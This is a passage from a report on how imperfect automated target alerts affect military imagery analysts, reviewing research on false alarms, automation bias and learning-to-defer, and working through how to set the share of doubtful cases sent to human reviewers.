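The software is equally good in every row. If a unit moved it from a front line full of vehicles to a quiet border, most of its alerts would become false, even with the same settings. At 2 percent prevalence, even a perfect hit rate would raise the positive predictive value only to 17 percent. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10 percent to 1.8 percent.

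Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because crashes are so rare, even a sensitive warning device with a low false-alarm rate would mostly warn drivers of crashes that were not about to happen. They expected this to make the warnings less effective, since experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false ones.

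Two studies of working air traffic control systems found that most of the alerts they examined were false or unnecessary. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at US en-route centres were nuisances, along with 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimate was inferred from how long alerts lasted and from whether and when controllers responded, so it partly assumes that controllers were right to ignore the alerts they ignored. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts instead reviewed all 315 conflict alerts from one West African airspace over 11 months and classed 313 as false.

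### Responding in proportion

When alarms are unreliable, most people respond to roughly the share they expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of their participants did this. The other 10 percent or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

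Matching works badly if analysts choose at random which alerts to answer. An analyst who acted on 15.5 percent of the 116 alerts would act on 18, and only about three of those would be real. Matching works better if the analyst can see from the picture which alerts look most likely to be real.

Checking every alert is safest but takes time. At a positive predictive value of 15.5 percent, an analyst must check six or seven alerts to find one target. At 90 seconds each, that is about ten minutes per target and nearly three hours for the whole set. Ten minutes is little time to spend finding a missile launcher but perhaps too much for a parked truck, so an analyst who skips most truck alerts may be making a reasonable choice. The habit becomes dangerous when the analyst also skips launcher alerts that look the same on the screen.

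### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

An alerting system also gives people information when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed that trust in such a system has two dimensions, compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (carrying on as normal when there is none). In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. In the example above, the software stays silent on 884 objects and only two of them are targets, so its silence is correct 99.8 percent of the time. A perfectly rational analyst would doubt the software's alerts and relax when there were none.

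Meyer's participants only partly adjusted. They kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and had the most trouble ignoring those built into the display they were judging. A yellow box drawn around an object in an image is this kind of warning.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 test trials. Eight students had no aid. The rest had a synthesized voice that announced failures. It was always right for one group and right on 60 percent of trials for two others. For one of these its errors were all misses, and for the other they were all false alarms.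 The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| 60% right, errors are misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| 60% right, errors are false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The students with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from those with no aid. False alarms made students slower and less accurate than having no aid did. Getty and colleagues had reported in 1995 that people respond more slowly to warnings with a low predictive value. With the false-alarm-prone aid, even true alerts took 1.69 seconds to answer, compared with 0.41 seconds when the aid was always right, probably because the students looked at the gauge before pressing the key.

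False alarms also reduced reliance on the aid. This aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. But before any alert their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 131 or less in the groups with no aid or a perfect one, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues thought that false alarms might be so noticeable that people conclude the whole system is bad. Rice and McCarley found the same pattern in 2011.

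In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, people flew a simulated drone and searched the ground while an aid monitored the aircraft's systems. According to Dixon and colleagues, eye tracking suggested that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks, although the experiment was too small for a firm conclusion.

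Other experiments differ on whether false alerts or misses do more harm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but did better at their other task. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people were more sensitive to misses. When the share of alerts that were correct fell from 90 to 70 percent, people followed alerts without checking about 25 percent less often. When the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98 to 93 percent, they trusted silence less often by the same amount.

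One reason for the difference may be that the false-alarm aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment alerted so often. It gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so its users had only eight chances to learn that no alert meant no target. Imagery software that gives no alert on 884 of every 1,000 objects would give an analyst far more evidence about whether the absence of an alert can be trusted, but only if the analyst was told whether those objects were targets.

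### The 70 percent rule

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007). They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had helped or hurt, then fitted a line to the scores against the aid's reliability, its overall percentage of correct outputs. The line crossed zero at 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval 63 to 77). Below that, an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

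An unreliable aid can make people do worse than they would without it, even though they could ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe observed that people keep depending on aids whose reliability is below about 75 percent. Alerts also interrupt people, even when nobody believes them.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, which wanted to know whether its conflict-prediction software was accurate enough for controllers' main displays. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is relative to the spread of the data. They estimated the crossover at 65 percent from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, close to the original estimate. But the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation.

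All nine comparisons in which the aid did harm came from two studies by one research group. One of these studies was the gauge experiment described above. Rein and colleagues point out that without those studies there would be no crossover, because every other aid in the set either helped or made no difference.

People in those two studies did several tasks at once, while people in most of the others did only one. Students searching for targets on an artificial display did much better with an aid that was correct 75 percent of the time, even though only 23 percent of its alerts were true. Volunteers screening images of baggage also benefited from an aid whose alerts were true 47 percent of the time. An alert that shows where to look can save a lot of searching when the person has no other task. By that reasoning, unreliable alerts would do more harm to an analyst who watches a feed while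 answering chat than to one who only reviews cases.

Reliability is also a poor basis for the rule when targets are rare. The software in the 2 percent example is correct about 90 percent of the time, which is above the threshold, but five out of six of its alerts are false. Software that never raised an alert would be correct 98 percent of the time. In the gauge experiment, both imperfect aids were 60 percent reliable, but one was much worse to work with. Positive predictive value seems a better basis, but the experiments don't establish a minimum for it either, because Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between it and whether an aid helped.

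Seventy percent may instead be the point at which people change how they use alerts. A later synthesis pooled 22 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. As the positive predictive value fell, people followed alerts blindly less often and checked them against the raw data more often, and the two trend lines crossed near 70 percent. Only three of the experiments measured checking after an alert, so the exact point is uncertain. Still, because checking takes time, an alert system whose predictive value drops from 80 to 60 percent could slow its users well before they began to ignore it.

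### Controllers who did not cry wolf

Experiments with students may overstate alert fatigue in trained crews. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for alert fatigue in radar records from five working facilities. For each of 497 conflict alerts, they used the aircraft tracks to determine whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how quickly, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other.

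Forty-seven percent of the conflict alerts that air traffic controllers received were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to respond late, or not at all, to true ones, which suggests that false alerts had not taught them to ignore the system. Aircraft at those facilities did not lose their required separation more often either. Controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded because they had already seen it developing.

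This is the best evidence in this area from professionals doing their real jobs, and it counts against any simple claim that false alerts make people stop responding. But five facilities are too few to reveal a modest effect, and about half the alerts were true, far more than in the West African airspace or the 2 percent example. The result also doesn't show that controllers were happy with their alerts. Rein and colleagues write that controllers generally thought a related tool, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, produced an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts.

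The controllers also had the advantage of watching the same aircraft continuously, so an alert mostly confirmed or contradicted something they already knew. An analyst watching a live feed is in a similar position, but one who reviews queued cases usually lacks that context.

### Why people miss rare targets

Analysts can become less likely to report targets when targets are rare, even if no software sends them false alerts. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested people on an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that this low-prevalence effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

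*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the images in screening work stay on view until the searcher moves on, unlike the brief signals in vigilance experiments.

A change in the response criterion explains part of it. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence for a rare target than for a common one. For an observer with sensitivity d′ who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is:

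c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

The cautious and ready analysts described earlier both had a d′ of 1.82. An analyst with that sensitivity who followed this rule would report 82 percent of targets at 50 percent prevalence, 56 percent at 20 percent prevalence, and only 11 percent at 2 percent prevalence, although the analyst could see just as well in each case. At 2 percent, the analyst would be right about 98 percent of the time but would miss most targets. If missing a target is 49 times worse than a false report, the best criterion at 2 percent prevalence is the same as it would be at 50 percent prevalence with the two errors equally bad. Analysts who are told only to "be accurate" have to guess how much worse a miss is than a false report.

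People may also stop searching too soon, or answer "nothing there" out of habit before they finish looking. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) found the low-prevalence effect in moving displays too, and attributed it to how strongly an object has to stand out before people respond to it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect is partly due to the kind of lapses that build up during a watch.

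The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made people readier to report a target without helping them see better. The extra false alarms may be acceptable when a miss would do serious harm.

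### Accepting a label without checking

When alerts are usually right, people can make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong one, which researchers call automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes this from complacency, in which people fail to notice that expected advice is missing. An analyst would show automation bias by accepting the software's label of "launcher" on a tractor, and complacency by passing over a launcher because the software drew no box around it.

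Even people who distrust an aid can agree with its false alarms. In the gauge experiment, students whose aid often raised false alarms knew that it did, and they still agreed with 35 percent of them.

Cues that point to a location seem especially powerful. In 2001, Yeh and Wickens tested cues laid over images of terrain that hid military targets, and they were concerned that a trusted cue draws attention away from the rest of the scene. In a more recent experiment with augmented-reality headsets, arrows and small maps showing a target's location helped searchers more than an icon showing its appearance. On the few occasions when the cue was wrong, however, people most often followed the most effective cue without carefully examining the images. The qualities that make a box around an object useful may therefore also make analysts more likely to accept it unchecked when it is wrong.

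Experiments with military tasks have had mixed results. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), software searched for military targets alongside a person in a drone simulator. Dixon and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, false alarms disrupted the person's other task at least as much as misses did. In a mine-detection task where people got advice from both a human and an automatic aid, the aid's false-alarm rate did not affect how much they trusted it. This may mean people are slow to notice how often an aid is wrong. If so, a survey of analysts' trust would not show whether that trust was deserved.

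Telling people how reliable an aid is may help them rely on it appropriately. In a combat-identification experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009), an aid labeled soldiers as friends or as "unknown". Its "friend" labels were always correct. Of the soldiers it marked unknown, 67 percent were genuine targets in one version of the aid and 80 percent in another. Participants who knew the figure relied on the aid more appropriately than those who did not. In Rein and colleagues' analysis, only the 80 percent version was significantly better than no aid.

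### From alerts to deferred cases

Little of this evidence comes from imagery analysts. None of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues pooled lists any among its participants. Most used students, and the volunteers who screened baggage were not professional screeners. The findings indicate how people in general treat software, and a unit's own analysts will probably show the same tendencies to a different degree.

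Deferred cases also differ from alerts because, in theory, they cannot be false alarms. An alert signals that a target is present, but a deferral only passes the decision to a person, so it is still correct if the analyst finds only a shed.

In practice, analysts will still notice how most cases turn out. In the invented example, 24 of the 120 deferred cases each hour hold a real target. An analyst who dismissed every case without looking would be right 80 percent of the time and miss all 24 targets. The 20 percent prevalence is much higher than the 1 percent in the baggage experiment, but it combines every kind of target. If only one of the 24 were a missile launcher, launchers would make up less than 1 percent of the queue, and analysts might well miss them even if they were good at finding trucks.

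Accepting the software's label is a worse policy for deferred cases than for the rest. If an analyst judging independently is right 82 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of a 90-second review, accepting every label would be more accurate on cases where the software is right 90 percent of the time. But on cases where the software is right only 55 percent of the time, accepting its labels would produce 45 errors in every 100 cases instead of 18. Deferred cases are harder than average, so the analyst may be right only 70 percent of the time on them, but that is still much better than 55. Analysts who have learned to trust the software's confident labels will therefore make more mistakes if they trust its labels on deferred cases too.

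When an analyst opens a case and sees a box marked "truck", the software has already suggested an answer. A unit could hide the label until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. This would probably add a few seconds to each review, and no experiment described here tested it on deferred imagery. The box itself is harder to remove, because without it the analyst would have to search the whole picture. Units could reasonably ask analysts to look around the box before closing a case, since a launcher parked beside a doubtful van may have no box of its own.

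Another option is to show the confidence score along with the label. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) gave people a visual alarm that showed how likely it was that an object on a simulated radar display was an enemy submarine. The alarm did not make them any better at telling submarines from other objects, but it changed how ready they were to report one and where they looked. A score would probably affect analysts in a similar way, helping those whose threshold for reporting was badly set but not making them better at telling targets from other objects.

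The way a statistic is presented also affects how well people use it. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out, for several diagnostic problems, how likely it was that a patient with a positive test had the disease. The physicians were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given the same information as counts of patients. An analyst is likewise more likely to make good use of "24 of the last 120 deferred cases held a target" than of a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

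Analysts also need to know how accurate the software is on the labels it keeps. A person who sees only doubtful cases sees the software at its worst, and the gauge experiment suggests that such people may also begin to distrust it when it does not flag a case. In the invented example, the software keeps 1,080 detections an hour. If uneasy analysts rechecked 5 percent of them, that would add 54 cases, or 81 minutes at 90 seconds each. The four analysts have only 60 minutes to spare between them, even if they do nothing but review, so the queue would grow without any rise in the deferral rate.

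## How to set the deferral rate from the number of analysts

A unit can prevent this kind of overload by setting the deferral rate to match the number of cases its analysts have time to review. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to decide what to do when more doubtful cases arrive than the analysts can review.

### A fixed rule

The simplest rule uses three numbers:

maximum deferral rate = target utilization × hourly capacity ÷ detections per hour

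In the invented example, four analysts who review without pause can complete 160 cases an hour. At a target utilization of 75 percent, they should receive no more than 120, which is 10 percent of the 1,200 detections. If messages and breaks leave each analyst 45 minutes an hour for review, capacity drops to 120 cases, so they should receive no more than 90 and the maximum deferral rate is 7.5 percent.

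The utilization target depends on how long cases can wait. At 75 percent utilization, about 2 percent of cases wait longer than five minutes, and at 90 percent, about 21 percent do. A unit tracking moving vehicles might want a target below 75 percent, while one working through the previous day's satellite images could set a higher one. No public research gives a figure for imagery analysts.

Supervisors may find even 75 percent utilization hard to defend because the time analysts spend waiting for cases looks like waste. At that rate, an analyst who is on task for 45 minutes an hour spends about 34 of them looking at cases and 11 waiting for one. Those 11 minutes are the spare capacity that keeps cases from waiting long.

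Any other reviewing uses the same allowance. If the four analysts recheck 54 of the software's confident labels every hour, as uneasy analysts might, only 66 of the 120 places remain for deferrals. The maximum deferral rate is then 5.5 percent, even if the analysts spend no time off task.

The rule also works in reverse, to find how many posts a chosen deferral rate needs:

posts = detections per hour × deferral rate × review time in seconds ÷ (3,600 × share of the hour on task × target utilization)

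If analysts spend 45 minutes of each hour on task, deferring 10 percent takes 5.3 posts, so the unit needs six. Staffing six posts around the clock requires about 26 people, at 4.3 people per post. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Its last column uses 6.4 people per post, which allows for leave, training and other duties in a 40-hour week.

| Deferral rate | Cases an hour | Posts | People, cover only | People, with all allowances |
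|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 13 | 19 |
| 7.5% | 90 | 4 | 17 | 26 |
| 10% | 120 | 6 | 26 | 38 |
| 15% | 180 | 8 | 34 | 51 |
| 20% | 240 | 11 | 47 | 70 |

Because the number of posts is rounded up, a small increase in the deferral rate can require several more people. Five posts would support a rate of 9.4 percent, so a unit that accepted that rate instead of 10 percent could manage with four to six fewer people.

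Planners should set the deferral rate from the number of detections in a busy hour. If that number can reach 1,800, four analysts who are each on task for 45 minutes of the hour can review only 5 percent of the detections.

A maximum rate also works differently from a confidence threshold. Under a fixed threshold of 0.80, the share of detections sent to analysts rises from 6 percent in clear air to 14 percent in haze. Under a fixed rate of 10 percent, the software always sends the 120 lowest-scoring cases an hour, so the workload stays constant but the score below which a case is reviewed changes. In haze, 48 labels an hour that score below 0.80 go forward unreviewed. In clear air, analysts spend time on 48 cases an hour that score above it. A sensible compromise is to defer everything below the threshold, up to the maximum rate. The unit then needs a policy for the 48 cases an hour left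 over in haze.

### Why deferring more can add errors

A unit might ask its analysts to work faster to avoid leftover cases. Whether this reduces errors depends on how much accuracy they lose.

Suppose the software ranks its 1,200 hourly detections by confidence, and the unit considers deferring the three least certain bands to analysts. Each band holds 5 percent of the detections, or 60 cases an hour. The software mislabels 40 percent of cases in the least certain band, 20 percent in the next and 10 percent in the third. Analysts misjudge 5 percent of cases in any band when unhurried and 12 percent when hurried. These error rates are also invented and are separate from those used earlier. The table leaves out the other 85 percent of detections, which are left to the software in every row.

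| Deferral rate | Software's errors an hour | Analysts' errors an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 5% | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 15%, unhurried | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 15%, hurried | 0 | 22 | 22 |

Deferring the third band removes three errors if the analysts keep their accuracy. But at 180 cases an hour, four analysts who are each on task for 45 minutes of the hour have only 60 seconds per case. If that pace raises their error rate to 12 percent, the unit makes more errors than it would if it deferred only 5 percent of cases.

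Haste does so much damage because it affects all 180 cases, including the 120 that the analysts were handling well. Deferring the third band offers so little benefit that a rise in the analysts' error rate from 5 to 6.7 percent would cancel it. But deferring the lowest band, where the software makes 24 errors, would be worthwhile even if analysts misjudged a third of its cases.

The result also depends on how accurate the analysts are when they have enough time. On the invented accuracy curve used earlier, they misjudge about 18 percent of cases in a 90-second review. At that rate, deferring 5 percent would leave 29 errors and deferring 10 percent would leave 28. Deferring 15 percent would leave 33, even with no time pressure, because the software is more accurate than the analysts on the third band. A unit that doesn't know its analysts' error rate on doubtful cases therefore can't tell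 whether more deferral helps.

### Hurrying or leaving cases out

When a unit has too many cases to review each one fully, it can shorten every review or skip some cases. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, worked out which is better for one operator who judges a queue of surveillance camera feeds. They assumed, as some psychological models predict, that the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve as review time increases. It stays low at first, climbs steeply around a critical time and then levels off.

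Suppose an analyst has two minutes for four cases, and the chance of a correct answer is 20 percent after 30 seconds and 80 percent after 60. Splitting the time equally gives 0.8 correct answers on average, while reviewing two cases for 60 seconds each and dropping the others gives 1.6. Srivastava and colleagues proved that, with N identical tasks and a total time T, the operator should choose the number of tasks m that maximizes m × f(T/m), where f(t) is the chance of being right after t seconds, then divide the time equally among those m tasks and drop the rest. If accuracy instead rises fastest at the start and more slowly afterwards, the operator should divide the time equally among all the tasks.

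In their model a dropped task earns nothing, but a deferred case that nobody reviews keeps the software's label, which may be right. The benefit of a review is therefore how much the analyst improves on that label. Suppose 240 equally doubtful cases arrive in an hour and four analysts can spend the whole hour on them. On the earlier accuracy curve, they would be right on 78 percent of cases if they reviewed all 240 for 60 seconds each, or on 82 percent if they reviewed only 160 for 90 seconds each.

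| Software is right on | Net gain from hurrying through 240 cases | Net gain from reviewing 160 fully |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 correct labels | 35 correct labels |
| 75% | 8 correct labels | 11 correct labels |

It is better for analysts to review more cases quickly when the software's labels are poor, because even a quick look improves on them. When the labels are fairly good, quick reviews add little, and analysts help more by reviewing fewer cases properly.

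Srivastava and colleagues also penalize delay, since every second spent on one case holds up all those behind it. The best time per case shrinks as the queue grows, down to a critical minimum below which the operator should skip the case. A unit could apply this by setting a minimum review time, so that analysts open only cases they can examine for at least, say, 45 seconds. The actual figure would have to come from the unit's own accuracy curve. The theory assumes identical tasks, and no experiment with imagery analysts has established whether their accuracy curve is S-shaped.

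### Rules that respond to the queue

A fixed deferral rate does not account for how many cases are waiting, so it can withhold doubtful cases from idle analysts and keep sending them when the queue is long. Some recent research replaces it with a deferral threshold that changes with the backlog.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that either answers a question itself or passes it to a queue of experts. They showed that the cheapest policy defers a case when:

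estimated accuracy < 1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ cost of an error)

The marginal cost of deferral is the cost of the review plus the extra delay for later cases. A longer queue increases that delay, so the threshold falls and the software keeps more cases.

Suppose an uncorrected error carries a penalty of 10 points and a review carries a penalty of 1. With a short queue, one more case adds 0.5 points for delay, so the threshold is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 10, or 0.85. With 40 cases waiting, the delay penalty might rise to 3 points, which would lower the threshold to 0.60. If the estimated accuracies match the scores, an analyst would still review the shape under the trees, which scored 0.55, but a case at 0.70 would go forward under the software's label. If the penalty for an error about a missile launcher is 100 points, the threshold for launchers is 0.96 even with 40 cases waiting.

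The rule therefore depends mostly on its penalties, which are hard to set. In their experiments, Saketos and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts could finish about one review for every three questions. With those penalties, their formula gives a threshold that never exceeds about 0.69, so the system keeps every answer that is more than 69 percent likely to be right, even when the experts are idle. A military unit would probably find that too permissive.

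The rule also needs a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues had each language model answer the same question 20 times and used the agreement among its answers as a confidence score. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79 percent of the time for one model and 68 percent for a smaller one. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the model's accuracy incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best policy that learned the true accuracy from experts' answers.

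Learning is difficult because the system gets feedback on an answer only when it defers the case. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look reliable, the system stops deferring cases at that level and gets no further feedback to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. An imagery unit has the same problem if its analysts see only low-scoring cases.

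Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied a larger version of the problem. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 human reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient because the numbers of posts and reviewers fluctuate.

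Their rule sends a post for review when the weighted loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the loss from the congestion that a review would cause. They calculate the first loss as the expected harm multiplied by how long the post will stay visible, and estimate the second from the number of similar posts already waiting. They proved that the average loss from relying only on software or only on people can grow in proportion to a post's lifetime, while under their rule it grows no faster than the square root of that lifetime.

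The lifetime term also applies to imagery. A wrong label on a building can stay in a database for years, as the outdated record of the Minab school did, while one on a moving truck may stop mattering within minutes. Analysts usually take urgent cases first, so a building with a doubtful label could wait indefinitely. A unit could reserve a few reviews an hour for long-lived labels.

Lykouris and Weng also found that borderline averages are a poor guide to which cases need review, because some kinds of post look harmless on average but vary so much that the software often gets individual ones wrong. The same might be true of vehicles under tree cover, where the software's average accuracy could be good even if it usually misses a few kinds of vehicle.

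Neither rule sets limits for individual analysts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), a study of fraud detection, sets a maximum number of cases for each analyst in each batch. The limits can change while the system runs, for example when someone is ill or starts late. The software estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly, then an optimisation program distributes the batch to minimise the total cost of errors within the limits. In the main scenario, missing a fraud cost nearly 18 times as much as a false alarm.

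In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods. The tests assigned roughly a tenth of the cases to each analyst and a tenth to the software, so they show the benefit of matching cases to people but give little evidence about how many cases to defer. The software learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each simulated analyst. An imagery analyst who clears 30 cases an hour would need about 97 working hours to make that many, and the unit would also have to find out the correct answer to each case.

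### When analysts make mistakes

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers see a post's true harm. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but people in the experiments on vigilance and alerts missed more targets as a watch went on and sometimes agreed with an aid's false alarms.

The threshold formula is easy to correct. Deferring a case to a fallible analyst still risks an error, so the software should defer only when:

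estimated accuracy < analyst's accuracy − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ cost of an error)

With a perfect analyst, this reduces to the original formula. With one who is right 82 percent of the time, the threshold in the short-queue example drops from 0.85 to 0.67. The original rule would send that analyst cases on which the software is 80 percent accurate, which would take time and barely improve accuracy. With the long queue, the threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.42, and the software would also keep the shape under the trees.

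An analyst's accuracy also changes during a shift. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a deferral system that counts the cases it sends to a person. In their model, accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls with each further case towards a minimum. The system has a limit on human reviews and chooses when to use them. On four sets of images, including colon tissue slides, it was more accurate than methods that assumed constant human performance, whatever share of cases the software handled.

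However, those tests used simulated people, and the simulation favours a system built around workload. Accuracy falls only when the simulated person reviews a case, and rest during a session does not restore it, so an analyst with an empty queue would never lose accuracy. The drone simulations described earlier suggest that long spells with little to do also weaken attention, so sending an analyst fewer cases could make performance worse if the analyst is bored rather than tired.

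*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes software that learns how each person's accuracy changes over time. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. The share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. The software checks whether a person's recent answers were right and defers to that person less when their accuracy drops.

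On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, average performance rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That gain is a poor guide to what a real unit would achieve, because Mou and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare. A better test used real answers from three people who had labeled small photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

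Most of the benefit in the photograph tests came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Removing all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points, as long as the decline followed that pattern. If the same is true of imagery analysts, a unit could get much of the gain from a timetable that lowers the deferral rate late in the shift, without tracking individuals. That would also avoid the danger, raised by Mou and colleagues, that managers could use accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

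They also warn that deferring less to a tired person reduces human oversight, which is harmful if the software is wrong. A system that rarely defers to someone also gets too few answers to detect when that person has recovered. A unit with spare staff can instead relieve an analyst whose accuracy is falling, so that a person still reviews the doubtful cases.

### When the analysts are busiest

Lowering the threshold as the queue grows lets more of the software's labels go forward without review when analysts are busiest. Those are often the hours when the labels are least reliable. Haze makes the software less accurate and lengthens the queue, which lowers the threshold and lets more doubtful labels through. In the invented example, haze produces 168 deferred cases an hour. If the rule cuts these to 120, the other 48 go forward unreviewed, and if the software is wrong about a quarter of them,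 that adds 12 wrong labels an hour.

Saketos and colleagues could reply that the alternatives are worse. With 168 cases arriving and at most 160 completed, the queue would grow until every answer came too late. If the penalties and accuracies are correct, their rule makes the available choice with the lowest penalty. But they assume that the relationship between confidence and accuracy does not change. An accuracy estimate learned in clear air will be too high in haze, so the rule would accept labels that it should defer. The same could happen on the first day of a campaign over unfamiliar terrain.

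A unit that plans to change its deferral threshold should ask its supplier to train the labeling software separately from the deferral rule. Some methods train the two together, which improves the software on the cases it will keep at the expense of those it will probably pass to analysts. Alves and colleagues train them separately and advise against joint training for real systems, because when too few analysts are on duty, the software has to label cases it was not trained to handle.

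A minimum threshold would limit the damage. A unit could require review of every label scoring below 0.70, however long the queue. It could set a higher minimum for launchers, but that would help only when the software labels a launcher correctly. A launcher labeled as a tractor would get the tractor's threshold. Minimums based on location, such as a higher one near schools or friendly troops, do not depend on the doubtful label.

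### What to do with unreviewed cases

A minimum threshold stops the software from deciding some cases on its own but gives analysts no more time, so the unit must choose what to do with the cases nobody reviews. It can accept the software's label, hold the case until an analyst is free, or mark the object unknown and take no action.

In the 30-minute surge described earlier, arrivals double to 240 an hour and 40 cases are left over at the end. We assume that the software mislabels 20 percent of these cases, that a fifth of them contain a real target, and that unhurried analysts misjudge 5 percent.

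| Treatment of the 40 cases | Wrong labels sent forward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the software's label | 8 | Someone may act on a wrong label |
| Hold for review | 2 | Cases wait up to 15 minutes |
| Mark as unknown | 0 | 8 real targets go unreported |

In the models of Saketos and colleagues and of Lykouris and Weng, the software's decision stands on cases that no one reviews. In the first model, it has to stand when the review queue is full. This suits both settings, since in the first a user is waiting for an answer and in the second a post must be either visible or removed. An intelligence unit has more choice about unreviewed cases because it does not have to label every object in a picture.

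Accepting the label is reasonable when nobody will act on an individual label. If the customer wants to know how busy a road is, eight wrong labels among hundreds of vehicles make little difference. Accepting a label that can lead to a strike is much riskier, particularly if later reviewers assume an analyst has already checked it.

The controller in Savla and Frazzoli's model holds cases, delaying tasks but never dropping them. This gives the fewest errors over a short surge if the analysts have spare capacity afterwards, but during twelve hours of haze they have none, and the held cases pile up. Holding also suits parked aircraft better than moving trucks.

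Marking a case as unknown prevents wrong labels, but it leaves a patrol without warning if the threat is real. It works only if everyone who receives the information understands "unknown" the same way. In the combat-identification experiment described earlier, most of the soldiers whom the aid marked as unknown were real targets, so someone used to such an aid might read "unknown" as "probably hostile". A commander could make the opposite mistake and treat an area full of unknown objects as empty. The written rule should therefore state that an unknown object is neither a target nor evidence that the area is clear, and that anyone planning to act there must ask for a review.

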